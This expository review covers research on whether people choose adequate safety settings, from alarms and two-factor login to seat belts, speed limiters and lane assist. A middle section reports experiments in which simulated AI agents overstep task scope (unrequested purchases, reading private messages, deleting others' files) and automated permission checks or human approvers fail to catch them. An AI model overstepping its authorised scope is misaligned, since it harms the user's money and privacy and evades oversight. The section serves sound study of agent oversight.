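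In *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds*, Wiczorek and Zirk (2019) gave participants in a simulated computer-security task either an alarm fixed at a conventional strict threshold or one whose threshold they could choose. Those who could choose trusted the alarm more, heeded it more often, performed better and reported less effort. This is the strongest laboratory evidence in favour of user choice, and it fits the argument that a strict alarm gives little protection once people ignore it.

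However, participants who could choose their threshold mostly preferred laxer ones. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from fewer false alarms, which a manufacturer could also achieve by fixing the threshold at a laxer level. Testing this would require a third group in which each participant was assigned a threshold that someone in the second group had chosen.

### Other ways to take or avoid a risk

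A person with a weak setting may compensate by being careful in other ways. Ben-Asher and Meyer (2018), in *The Triad of Risk-Related Behaviors (TriRB)*, studied this with a game similar to Tetris. Players tried to earn as much as possible while occasional attacks threatened their earnings. An alarm warned of possible attacks, and players could act to limit their losses.

Ben-Asher and Meyer recorded how much players used the security features, how much they left exposed to attack and how they responded to warnings. The cost of protection, the reliability of the alarm and the severity of attacks affected each behaviour differently, and players adjusted all three behaviours as they gained experience. The researchers describe the use of security features as a long-term strategy, exposure as a short-term tactic and the response to a warning as an immediate manoeuvre. Someone who uses less protection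 because of its cost may therefore still limit what an attacker could take.

A follow-up experiment, *Three Dimensions of User Risk-Taking*, looked for a common trait behind these behaviours. Its 83 participants played the same kind of game and completed four standard measures of willingness to take risks. Different measures were associated with different behaviours, with no sign of a single tendency to be reckless in every way. Switching off protection and behaving dangerously may therefore be less closely linked than the simplest account of self-selection assumes.

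Risk compensation requires people to respond to the protection they have. In an experiment by Ben-Yaakov, Meyer and colleagues (2020), *User detection of threats with different security measures*, participants could buy a firewall, an intrusion alarm or insurance before sorting events into malicious and harmless ones. The purchases helped them score higher, but they did not properly adjust their later decisions to the protection they had bought. Designers therefore can't assume that someone who chooses a strong setting will know how to behave with it.

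### Paying for a safer login

Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, gave people a more everyday choice. Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online work platform, logged in to a simulated bank account over five days and could keep up to $5. At the start they decided whether to turn on two-factor authentication, which required a code from their phone at every login. A computer program picked accounts at random to "hack" and emptied them. Participants knew their chance of being hacked (1, 20 or 50 per cent) and the share of hacks that two-factor authentication would prevent (50 or 90 per cent).

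The protection took participants time, which Redmiles and colleagues valued at $4.97 an hour, their estimate of what people earn on the platform. They compared the value of that time with the money the protection could be expected to save. By this measure, 48 per cent of the 125 people who finished the first round made the better choice. In a second round with new, randomly assigned risks, 58 per cent of 107 people did.

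Participants erred in both directions. In the first round, only 33 per cent of those at the lowest risk declined the protection, although it was never worth the time. At the highest risk, where it was always worth the time, 63 per cent took it. By the second round, these figures had risen to 46 and 75 per cent. A minimum setting would have helped the high-risk people who went without protection, but not the larger share of low-risk people who took it unnecessarily.

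In estimating who chose well, Redmiles and colleagues counted the stated chance of a hack once per game, although the program ran every evening. If each evening carried a new chance of a hack, protection was worth more than they calculated, and some of the protection that seemed needless may have been sensible.

In the first choice, the odds of turning on the protection were higher when hacking was more likely and when the protection worked better. The odds were also 2.3 times as high for people who started with the full $5 and could lose it as for people who started with $1 and earned the rest. The amount at stake was the same, so this difference comes from how people saw the money. Neither the strength of people's passwords nor their stated intentions about security predicted what they chose.

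Participants' earlier choices mattered most. People who had turned on the protection in the first round had 83 times the odds of doing so in the second as people who had not, although the risks in the two rounds were unrelated. Redmiles and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stick with a first decision. A lasting dislike of typing codes would produce the same pattern. Either way, a setting chosen under one level of risk may stay in place after the risk has changed.

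Redmiles and colleagues also estimated the effect of offering this protection to all workers on the platform. Making it compulsory would lose a net $126 per 1,000 workers, while having only those who benefit turn it on would gain $96. They stress that their assumptions are arbitrary, including that a quarter of workers have weak passwords and that these workers face a 20 per cent yearly risk of being hacked. The $96 gain also depends on every worker choosing correctly, and only about half of the people in the experiment did.

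### Standing rules for an AI agent

Users of AI agents can set their own protection by writing rules about which kinds of action the agent may take. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people protect themselves better by writing such rules in advance than by deciding case by case.

The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Yan calls these seven overreach.

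One group approved or denied every action. A second group had automatic review, in which an AI model allowed eight actions and left the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

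The people who wrote rules blocked about 40 per cent of overreach, compared with 60 per cent for those who approved each action and 54 per cent for those with automatic review. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). All three groups let through nearly all of the necessary actions.

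Little overreach went ahead automatically, because most rules required the assistant to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

Rule-writers also approved more readily than the other groups. They said yes to 67 per cent of the overreach they saw, compared with 40 per cent among people who were asked to approve each action. Part of this gap could arise because people who set "never" for a category did not see those prompts, and they may have been the ones most likely to refuse. But that cannot explain why rule-writers blocked less in total, since the total includes everything the "never" rules stopped.

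Reading private information is the clearest case. Every such request during the day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking anything useful. Twenty-three of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask" instead, and then approved 32 of the 46 requests. Choosing "ask" was reasonable, because they did not know in advance what the assistant would try to read. The approvals are harder to defend by the participants' own standards. Before the task, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle examples of the same actions. In 56 cases, a rule-writer had answered "never" but later set a rule of "ask", and in 24 of those cases the person then approved the action.

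Some approvals may not have been mistakes, because Yan defines overreach by what the task required, and people may have wanted some of the extra help. Among those who decided on every action, 88 per cent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 per cent let it announce the trip publicly. The simulation also put none of their real money or privacy at risk.

The three groups felt about equally in control and gave similar ratings for effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the system. The rule-writers faced 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they did not reliably save time once the time they spent on the rules is included. People who judged the system by how it felt would have had no reason to notice that it was protecting them less.

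Two features of the study weaken its conclusions. Yan initially assigned people to the groups at random, but later recruited more people for the rules group alone because it was smaller than the others, and these recruits may have differed from the earlier ones. Among the 94 people from the original random assignment, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25 and 19 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. Second, after a correction for testing several comparisons, the difference from approving each action was still statistically significant, but the difference from automatic review was not.

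The design also cannot show why the rule-writers approved so much, because they differed from the other groups in when they decided, what they decided about and how many prompts they saw. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, which would be a form of risk compensation, but Yan did not test this.

### Approving dangerous commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who saw every action caught far less than those in Yan's study. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to use the coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation was about. Once in each session, the text of an approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text was different.

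The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked all but six of the commands that testers refused, and another 800 that testers approved. If the testers had reviewed the 116 commands that auto mode missed, they would therefore have stopped six.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this pattern, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized how late in a session the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, part of the decline could reflect differences between testers who had long sessions and those who had short ones.

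The comparison covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would score 100 per cent, so a full comparison would also need the number of harmless commands that each side refused in the same experiment. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures from real use, in which auto mode blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions and missed 17 per cent of dangerous ones. These figures suggest that auto mode's results do not come from blocking indiscriminately. However, Anthropic sells the product and published the experiment to support its decision to make auto mode the default.

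The testers also had little reason to be careful, because they were not working on their own projects and a destructive command put nothing of theirs at risk. Under the threshold formula, a person who loses nothing from a miss never has a reason to refuse. Developers with their own files at risk might look more closely, but they might also be in more of a hurry.

People caught much more in an experiment where reviewing requests was their only job. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked each of 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests from an agent, six of which broke the user's instructions. Some violations were visible only in the agent's earlier steps. For example, an agent asked to send an auditor summary totals might ask to send a file it had built from the raw invoices.

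Volunteers refused 45 per cent of the unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt. The figure rose to 57 per cent when the prompt showed the exact details of the action, and to 68 per cent when it also showed the user's original instructions and a log of what the agent had done. Volunteers who saw the same facts reorganised around the likely consequence refused 76 per cent, but the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance.

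Better information mainly helped people tell safe requests from unsafe ones. With the fullest prompt, people refused unsafe requests 31 points more often than with the plainest one, but refused legitimate requests only 6 points more often. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fullest prompt, compared with 16 with the ordinary one, and volunteers found the work much more demanding. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take nearly half an hour.

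| Experiment | Dangerous or excessive requests | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Anthropic, all sessions | 1 per session | 13.6% |

People stopped the smallest share of dangerous requests in Anthropic's experiment, where such requests were rarest, even though its commands were clearly dangerous and some of the violations in the volunteers' requests were well hidden. That suggests lapses of attention more than difficulty in recognising danger, but the three experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and prompts. Real work resembles Anthropic's experiment in that most of an agent's requests are harmless. Experiments in which half the requests are unsafe show how well people can catch them when they expect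 trouble, and probably overstate how well they do in ordinary work.

### When the automatic check does badly

A later experiment gave much worse results for automatic checks than auto mode's 89 per cent, which weakens the case for users handing approval over to the software. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checks in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each agent worked through 128 maintenance tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Yang and colleagues counted an action as out of scope if it affected anything the task's answer key did not allow the agent to change.

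| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the checks was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorised one. Some of these numbers are small, and the checks can give different results for the same action. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's check missed 10 in one run and 16 in another.

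The main difference from Anthropic's experiment is that most of the out-of-scope actions here looked like ordinary work, whereas Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets but does not say whose files. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but it proposes to delete a colleague's. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules like this, which appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

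The high miss rates reflect the requests as much as the checks, because nobody could have applied those rules without knowing them. The tasks came from a test that Ji and colleagues had deliberately made ambiguous. Other tests of Claude Code's check have produced much lower miss rates: 7 per cent for attacks devised by the AI safety company Apollo Research, 11 per cent in the experiment with paid testers and 17 per cent in real use. The tests differed in the version used and in what counted as dangerous.

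People also disagree about which actions are risky. In Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers classified 125 agent actions as risky or not and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A miss rate therefore depends partly on which actions the researchers counted as risky.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that said what the agent was allowed to change, such as only files belonging to a particular person and project. On the same actions, the checks missed between 8 and 26 per cent of those 132, down from between 67 and 92 per cent. They also blocked fewer authorised actions. Claude Code's false blocks, for example, fell from 42 to 2 per cent. A clear instruction thus reduced both kinds of error, whereas moving a threshold can only reduce one by increasing the other.

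Neither a stronger model nor more information achieved this by itself. A newer model appeared to cut Claude Code's misses from ten to one, but only because it declined to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block. Letting the check read the results of the agent's earlier commands did not reduce misses when the request was vague. When the request stated the limits, the same information cut the miss rate from 9 to 2 per cent, because the check could then determine who owned what.

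Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 attempts. The sentence gave better protection than any of the checks, and only the user could supply it.

However, Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so every sentence was complete and correct, whereas real users would have to think of the limits themselves. Yan's participants had the simpler task of choosing one of three words for each of four categories, but still left four-fifths of the decisions for later. Together, the experiments show that explicit limits work well but that people may not set them.

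Yang and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same actions, so their results cannot show whether a user would have done better than the checks. The person who wrote the request would at least know whose files they meant. Anthropic's testers lacked this advantage because they did not own the project. Neither experiment tested the case where human approval can help most, when a project's owner reviews an action whose danger depends on something only the owner knows.

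### Ability and choice

These experiments show that people can respond sensibly to risk when someone tells them how large it is. They adjust alarm settings in the right direction and take up more protection as hacking becomes more likely. They are worse at weighing costs properly, spotting a rare danger among many routine requests and committing to a rule in advance. People did not always choose too little protection. Students with different information erred in opposite directions, and many people in the bank experiment took protection that wasn't worth their time.

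The experiments mostly assigned people a setting, but outside the laboratory people choose their own. All of Anthropic's testers reviewed commands by hand. Developers who choose to do that may be more careful than the average tester, so 13.6 per cent may be too low for them. Likewise, people who choose to write standing rules may write firmer ones than Yan's participants, who had to write them for the study.

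Wiczorek and Zirk provide one of the few clues about who would choose less protection. They compared participants' personalities with the thresholds they picked and found that people more willing to take financial risks chose laxer ones. No other trait mattered. In a simulated task, these people lose points for that choice. The experiment can't show whether they would also weaken the protection in their own cars or computers, or whether they are the most likely to have an accident, because both depend on habits and circumstances that a researcher cannot assign.

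## Field trials with drivers: who switches protection off, and who drives less carefully with it

Drivers who don't wear seat belts tend to have more violent crashes than drivers who do. Leonard Evans showed this in *Safety belt effectiveness* (1994), using US crash investigations that estimated how much each car's speed changed in the impact. The greater the change, the less likely the driver was to be wearing a belt. A belt can't alter how hard a car hits something, so the pattern must come from differences between the drivers. Evans called this self-selection "selective recruitment".

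A comparison of all belted with all unbelted drivers suggests that belts prevent 60 per cent of injuries. When Evans allowed for crash severity, the estimate fell to 40 per cent.

Inaccurate records could explain some of the pattern. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, notes that traditional investigations of minor crashes recorded belt use less accurately than modern crash recorders do, because the driver had usually left before anyone checked. If some unbelted drivers in minor crashes said they had worn a belt, belt use would appear to fall as crashes got more severe, even without any selection.

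Photographs of drivers on the road in Michigan, taken before the state required belts, avoid this problem. Researchers noted whether each driver wore a belt, then used the number plate to look up the driver's record of crashes and traffic offences. Evans's *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991) combined four comparisons of this kind with three based on fatal crashes. On average, unbelted drivers were 53 per cent more likely to be involved in a crash, and individual estimates ranged from 28 to 86 per cent. The gap was smallest for collisions between two vehicles, in which a careless driver can hit a careful one.

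Evans (1987), in *Estimating Fatality Reductions from Increased Safety Belt Use*, turned this gap into a formula for the effect of wider belt use:

F = E × u × (1 + ku²) / (1 + k)

F is the fraction of deaths prevented compared with nobody wearing a belt, u is the share of drivers who wear one, and E is the reduction in a wearer's risk of death, about 0.41. The number k measures selection and would be 0 if belted and unbelted drivers were alike. The 53 per cent gap makes it 0.47.

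With these values, raising belt use from 20 to 40 per cent cuts deaths by 6.7 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent if there were no selection. Raising it from 80 to 100 per cent prevents nearly twice as many deaths as raising it from 20 to 40, because the last drivers to buckle up are the riskiest. However, Evans measured the gap only when 14 per cent of drivers wore belts. The rest of the curve depends on the assumption that crash risk rises steadily with reluctance to wear a belt.

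### Eighteen drivers and a speed limiter

A speed limiter stops people driving fast, so fast drivers have a direct reason to switch it off. Jamson (2006), in *Would those who need ISA, use it?*, tested whether they do. Ten people drove a 35 km route in a simulator, and eight others drove a 70 km route on real roads. Everyone drove their route once without the limiter, then again with it, three times in the simulator or twice on the road. The limiter was on at the start of each of these later drives, and drivers could turn it off and on with buttons on the steering wheel. Jamson told them to use it as much or as little as they wished.

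On the road, drivers who sped more tended to use the limiter less. The correlation between speeding and use was −0.43, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. In the simulator, the correlation was −0.05. Faster simulator drivers liked the limiter less than slower ones did, but they used it about as much. Most simulator drivers also used it very inconsistently from one drive to the next.

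Eight drivers are too few to establish Jamson's conclusion that the drivers who would benefit most from the limiter are the ones who choose not to use it. She marks the correlation of −0.43 as statistically significant, but with eight people the usual test requires a correlation of at least 0.64, or 0.74 in its stricter form. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.87 to +0.39. The simulator result is nearly as uncertain, so the two studies do not clearly disagree.

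The limiter seems to have reduced speeding on some roads even though drivers could switch it off. In the urban 30 mph (48 km/h) zones of the road study, the share of time drivers spent at least 10 per cent over the limit fell from 18 to 13 per cent. It fell by a similar amount in 40 mph zones. In the simulator's urban areas, it fell by about 30 per cent of its original level. On faster roads there was little speeding to begin with, and it barely changed. But no group drove the same route repeatedly without the limiter, so some of the fall could have come from drivers getting to know the route.

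While drivers had the limiter off, they were usually driving slowly enough that it would have made no difference. On the road, they had it off for about 40 per cent of the time but exceeded the speed limit for only about 10 per cent.

The exception was a rural 30 mph zone, which Jamson also describes as a village, just after a 60 mph stretch. Drivers used the limiter there only about 30 per cent of the time and sped as much as they had without it. They said they felt pressed by the traffic behind. Unlike overconfidence or a taste for speed, this reason for choosing a weak setting depends on what other people's cars do. A driver with the only limited car on the road has to hold up traffic to keep to the limit. If every car had a limiter, much of that pressure would disappear.

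Use of the limiter also fell by about 10 per cent between the two road drives, which were about a week apart. The drop could have been the start of a steady decline or a reaction to an unpleasant first drive, and two drives are too few to tell which.

### Seventy-nine drivers over six months

*Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) describes a much larger test, which the UK government paid for between 2004 and 2006. The researchers lent 79 people a car with a speed limiter for six months of everyday driving. Some lived around Leeds, a large city, and others in a more rural part of Leicestershire. About half were private motorists, and the rest drove for work. The limiter was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last. The drivers covered 570,660 km in total.

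Drivers could override the limiter by pressing a button or pushing the accelerator to the floor. It came back on by itself when the car slowed to below the limit or entered a new speed zone (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008, *Executive Summary of Project Results*), so drivers who wanted it off had to override it again each time.

| Speed limit | Distance over the limit, month before | Four months with limiter | Month after | Distance with limiter overridden |
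|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 39.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| 40 mph | 28.4% | 23.9% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| 50 mph | 27.8% | 24.1% | 28.7% | 7.0% |
| 60 mph | 6.8% | 5.7% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| 70 mph | 31.3% | 24.5% | 33.0% | 16.3% |

Speeding fell when the limiter came on and returned when it went off. This is stronger evidence of the limiter's effect than Jamson's before-and-after comparison, because growing familiarity with the car would not explain why drivers sped again in the sixth month. The fall was statistically significant on every type of road in the table except those with a 60 mph limit, where bends and traffic already kept most drivers below that speed.

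The figures understate the limiter's effect. It took effect gradually, so a car could drift slightly over the limit downhill or after entering a slower zone, and many drivers relied on the pedal instead of watching the speedometer. The limiter mainly removed high speeds. On 70 mph roads, the speed that drivers stayed below for 85 per cent of the distance fell from 78 to 74 mph, and the average fell from 67 to 64.

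Drivers in the UK trials overrode the limiter for about 9 per cent of the distance over all roads. Jamson's drivers had theirs off for 40 per cent of the time and were speeding with it off for 10 per cent of the time. The 9 per cent is closer in meaning to the 10 per cent, because the limiter in the UK trials switched itself back on when the car's speed fell below the limit. How long a setting lasts can therefore change the apparent rate of rejection fourfold, even when people drive the same way.

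### Do the drivers who need the limiter most override it most?

Lai and colleagues say the people who most needed the limiter generally tended to use it least. Some of their figures support this, with men overriding it more than women and younger drivers more than older ones. Lai and Carsten (2012), in *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation ISA deliver*, reach the same conclusion and compare it to the pattern found with other safety systems.

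The comparison closest to Jamson's question had more mixed results. Before the trials, drivers filled in a questionnaire about whether they intended to speed, and Lai and colleagues divided them into groups with stronger and weaker intentions.

| Speed limit | Limiter overridden, stronger intention to speed | Limiter overridden, weaker intention to speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 7.8% | 8.4% |
| 40 mph | 6.9% | 8.5% |
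| 50 mph | 8.5% | 5.7% |
| 60 mph | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 70 mph | 20.1% | 11.8% |

The trials confirm Jamson's finding on 70 mph roads, which are mostly motorways. Drivers who meant to speed overrode the limiter there nearly twice as much as other drivers. On 30 and 40 mph roads they overrode it slightly less, so the trials don't confirm her finding in towns, where speeding is most likely to endanger pedestrians and cyclists.

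The table is an imperfect test of Jamson's finding because she compared use of the limiter with how much people sped, while the table is based on what people said they intended. Stated intentions explained only 11 per cent of the variation in how much drivers sped. A closer test would compare each driver's speeding in the first month with that driver's use of the override in the next four. The figures also pool all the kilometres driven, so a few people with long motorway commutes could account for much of the gap at 70 mph.

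The volunteers may also have been safer than average. Lai and colleagues turned away people with convictions for offences such as drink-driving and anyone who had been in more than two accidents in the previous three years. If the most dangerous drivers are the most likely to reject a limiter, a trial without them will underestimate selection.

People who drove for work overrode the limiter less than private motorists did on 30 mph roads (5.5 per cent of the distance, compared with 10.6 per cent) but more on 70 mph roads (19.6 per cent, compared with 13.8 per cent). Lai and colleagues suggest that employers had taught their drivers to respect limits in towns, but that the same drivers saw little wrong with speeding on fast roads. Pressure to get to appointments on time might also explain the higher figure on 70 mph roads, but the trials did not test this.

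Drivers also overrode the limiter more often as they gained experience with it. *Long term effect intelligent speed adaptation driver behaviour* found the same trend in long-term trials in the UK and Sweden, and no general point at which it levelled off. A short trial may therefore overestimate how much protection people will keep. But a literature search published by the InteractIVe Consortium, a research partnership on vehicle safety systems, found that speed assistance still had an effect after up to three years of use.

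Edinburgh Napier University's *Adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance in UK Vehicles* (2024) estimates from field trials that a speed limiter in every car could reduce serious road injuries by up to 29 per cent, compared with 12 per cent if drivers can override it and 3 per cent if the system only gives advice. These are projections from changes in speed, not counts of injuries in the trials. If they are about right, letting drivers override the limiter would lose more than half of the possible benefit, but an overridable limiter would still prevent four times as many serious injuries as advice.

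Rewarding people for keeping the system on may not reach the drivers who most need it. *The potential for intelligent speed adaptation (ISA) to assist with road safety*, a 2024 review by Tate, Frith and colleagues for New Zealand's transport agency, found that incentives to follow speed advice worked better on drivers who were already more compliant. Rewards did improve repeat offenders' behaviour when combined with ISA, which also served as a means of control.

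### Selection and compensation are different claims

Selective recruitment concerns who is protected, while risk compensation concerns what people do once they are protected.

When users are compared with non-users, selection and compensation can mask each other, because selection makes protected drivers look safer than the protection itself makes them, while compensation makes them look more dangerous. In Evans's data on pedestrians killed by cars, unbelted drivers were involved in more of these deaths than their numbers would predict, so belt wearers were not the greater danger to pedestrians. But some belt wearers could still have become less careful than before, if they had been much more careful than other drivers to start with.

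Selection and compensation also lead to different predictions about compulsory protection. Selection makes a law more valuable if it reaches people who would otherwise refuse protection. But if compensation is strong, the same law will do less good than engineers expect and may put other people at risk. In 1975 the American economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, and that this had cancelled much or all of its benefit.

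Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road safety research centre, gives the example of an airbag that reduces the risk of injury in a crash by 25 per cent. If drivers then take less care and have 10 per cent more crashes, their injuries fall by 17.5 per cent instead of 25. Crashes would have to rise by a third to cancel the benefit completely. Pedestrians are worse off in either case, because they face the extra crashes without an airbag. A protection can therefore still benefit drivers who become less careful with it, while harming other people.

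### Seat belt laws

Evans's 1991 chapter gives a simpler explanation than riskier driving for the small effects of early seat belt laws, which had seemed to support Peltzman. Campaigners had promised large falls in deaths, and when none appeared, some researchers concluded that belted drivers were taking more risks. According to the chapter, US laws typically raised belt use from about 20 to about 40 per cent, and because the safer drivers complied first, deaths among the people covered should have fallen by only 6.7 per cent. A fall of this size would be hard to see in a state with 300 such deaths a year, where chance alone commonly changes the total by about 6 per cent from one year to the next.

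The seat belt law passed in the Australian state of Victoria in 1970 allows a rough check on whether drivers compensate for belts by driving less carefully. By one estimate, the law reduced deaths among drivers and front passengers by about 12 per cent in its first year, when about half of them wore belts. Assuming no compensation, Evans's formula gives a fall of 16 per cent if nobody wore a belt before the law, and 12 per cent if 15 per cent of people did. The estimated fall is therefore close to what belts should achieve if people drive as they did before. Drivers may still have compensated a little, since deaths change from year to year for many other reasons, but full compensation would have meant no fall.

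### Taxi drivers with better brakes

To test compensation properly, researchers have to decide who gets the protection. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a Munich trial that randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. These brakes stop the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. They had shown clear safety advantages in tests, but the researchers hypothesized that drivers would cancel these out by being less cautious.

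The taxis with anti-lock brakes had somewhat more accidents than the others over the same mileage. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in some conditions. This is the best evidence for full compensation, because the drivers had not chosen their own brakes. The changes in behaviour plausibly explain the accidents, but the researchers recorded acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986, while the accident data came from 1981 to 1983.

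Anti-lock brakes can also fail to reduce accidents for reasons unrelated to careless driving. US crash data suggest that on wet roads, anti-lock brakes make a car about 32 per cent less likely to hit the car ahead but about 30 per cent more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react. In Britain, the transport research organisation TRL found more accidents among women and older men with anti-lock brakes, even when they knew how the brakes worked. One of the explanations it offered was that younger men may find it easier to press the pedal hard enough.

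Drivers may compensate more for equipment they can feel working. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) used video to measure how 213 taxis were driven on the way to Oslo airport. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely. The researchers found no similar effect for airbags, which drivers notice only in a crash. They also found no link between either device and speed, though heavy traffic may have kept drivers from going faster.

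The Oslo drivers had not been assigned their cars at random, so this result could reflect which drivers had which cars. Drivers with anti-lock brakes also wore seat belts less often, which would fit the idea that they felt safe, but the researchers found that the drivers' backgrounds and other features of the cars could explain the difference.

A later American study has the same difficulty. Motor Authority's *Airbag and ABS safety in the spotlight again* reports that the study covered 1,307 drivers and 614 accidents, and that its researchers believed less vigilant driving had offset the modest benefits of airbags and anti-lock brakes. Car manufacturers, who have an interest in the answer, objected that the sample was too small and that their own findings contradicted the study's.

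### Did drivers compensate for the speed limiter?

A speed limiter leaves drivers less room to compensate than better brakes do, because it directly restrains the most obvious way of taking more risk. Drivers can still respond by following too closely, paying less attention or going faster where they are below the limit.

Lai and colleagues found no sign that drivers sped up elsewhere to make up for the limiter. It cut speeds above the limit and left the pattern of lower speeds unchanged. Drivers braked very suddenly 6.5 times per 100,000 km with the limiter (22 times in four months), compared with 9.9 times per 100,000 km without it (21 times in two months). The lower rate suggests fewer close calls, but with so few events, the difference could be due to chance. Still, sudden braking did not become more common, as it should have if drivers had been compensating strongly.

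Drivers also did not speed more than before once the limiter was switched off. They sped about as much in the last month as in the first, so they had not learned to drive more slowly or become impatient to make up for lost speed.

Attention is harder to measure from a car's speed records. Drivers in the UK trials told Carsten and colleagues that they paid more attention to pedestrians and other road users with the limiter on, though they felt at greater risk when overtaking or driving in fast traffic. But Tate and colleagues heard a worry that drivers whose speeding is reported to an employer might watch their speed so closely that they notice less of the road. In their review, Tate and colleagues found no harmful distraction from well-designed phone apps that warn about speed, and said that getting drivers to use the apps consistently may be the harder problem.

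## How drivers set the assistance systems in their own cars

Drivers in the UK speed-limiter trials used borrowed cars and knew that researchers were recording them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, studies cars that people own. Its observers check which safety systems are on when customers bring cars to a dealership for service. They include only systems that keep their last setting when the engine restarts, so the observers see the setting that someone left.

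The first check of drivers' settings covered 184 Hondas. All but one had forward collision warning, which alerts the driver when the car is closing too fast on the vehicle ahead, turned on. ITS International reported that only a third had lane departure warning on, so about two-thirds had the collision warning on but not the lane warning. Drivers who thought they were too skilled to need any help would have turned off both warnings.

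The lane warning had a simple off button, which could explain part of the difference. But the Honda CR-V also had a button for its collision system, and none of the six CR-Vs checked had that system turned off.

In 2016, observers checked 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers and found lane systems turned on in 51 per cent, compared with at least 90 per cent for other types of crash avoidance system (IIHS, *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, 2017). By 2023, the figure for lane systems had risen to 87 per cent of 2,384 vehicles (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, 2024).

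### Why more drivers now leave lane systems on

Manufacturers changed their lane systems between the two studies. In 2016, the system in more than half of the cars could only warn the driver. By 2023, the system in 99 per cent of them could also steer or brake the car back into its lane. Most of the manufacturers in the 2023 study had replaced beeps with a vibrating steering wheel. In just over half of the cars, drivers had to go through a settings menu to turn the system off.

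| Manufacturer | Main lane alert | How drivers turn the system off | Lane system on | Lane correction on, where fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kia | Sound | Button | 56% | 46% |
| Hyundai | Sound | Button | 63% | 58% |
| Honda | Vibration, then sound | Button or menu | 75% | 56% |
| Ford | Vibration | Button | 78% | 35% |
| Volvo | Vibration | Button or menu | 93% | 89% |
| Mazda | Vibration or sound, as the driver prefers | Button or menu | 99% | 97% |

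The two manufacturers that still relied on sound had the lowest rates, but their cars also had a simple off button. After allowing for manufacturer and other differences, Cox and colleagues found that systems with a menu were 15 per cent more likely to be on than those with a button. Still, an easy off switch seems to matter little if drivers don't want to use it. Among Mazdas with a button that kept its setting, only 1 per cent had the system off.

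The rise from 51 to 87 per cent overstates the change, because Mazdas and Volvos had the highest rates and made up about 60 per cent of the cars in 2023. If each of the six manufacturers counted equally, the 2023 figure would be 77 per cent. But use rose in Fords, in Hondas and in Volvos, so the mix of cars does not explain all of the increase.

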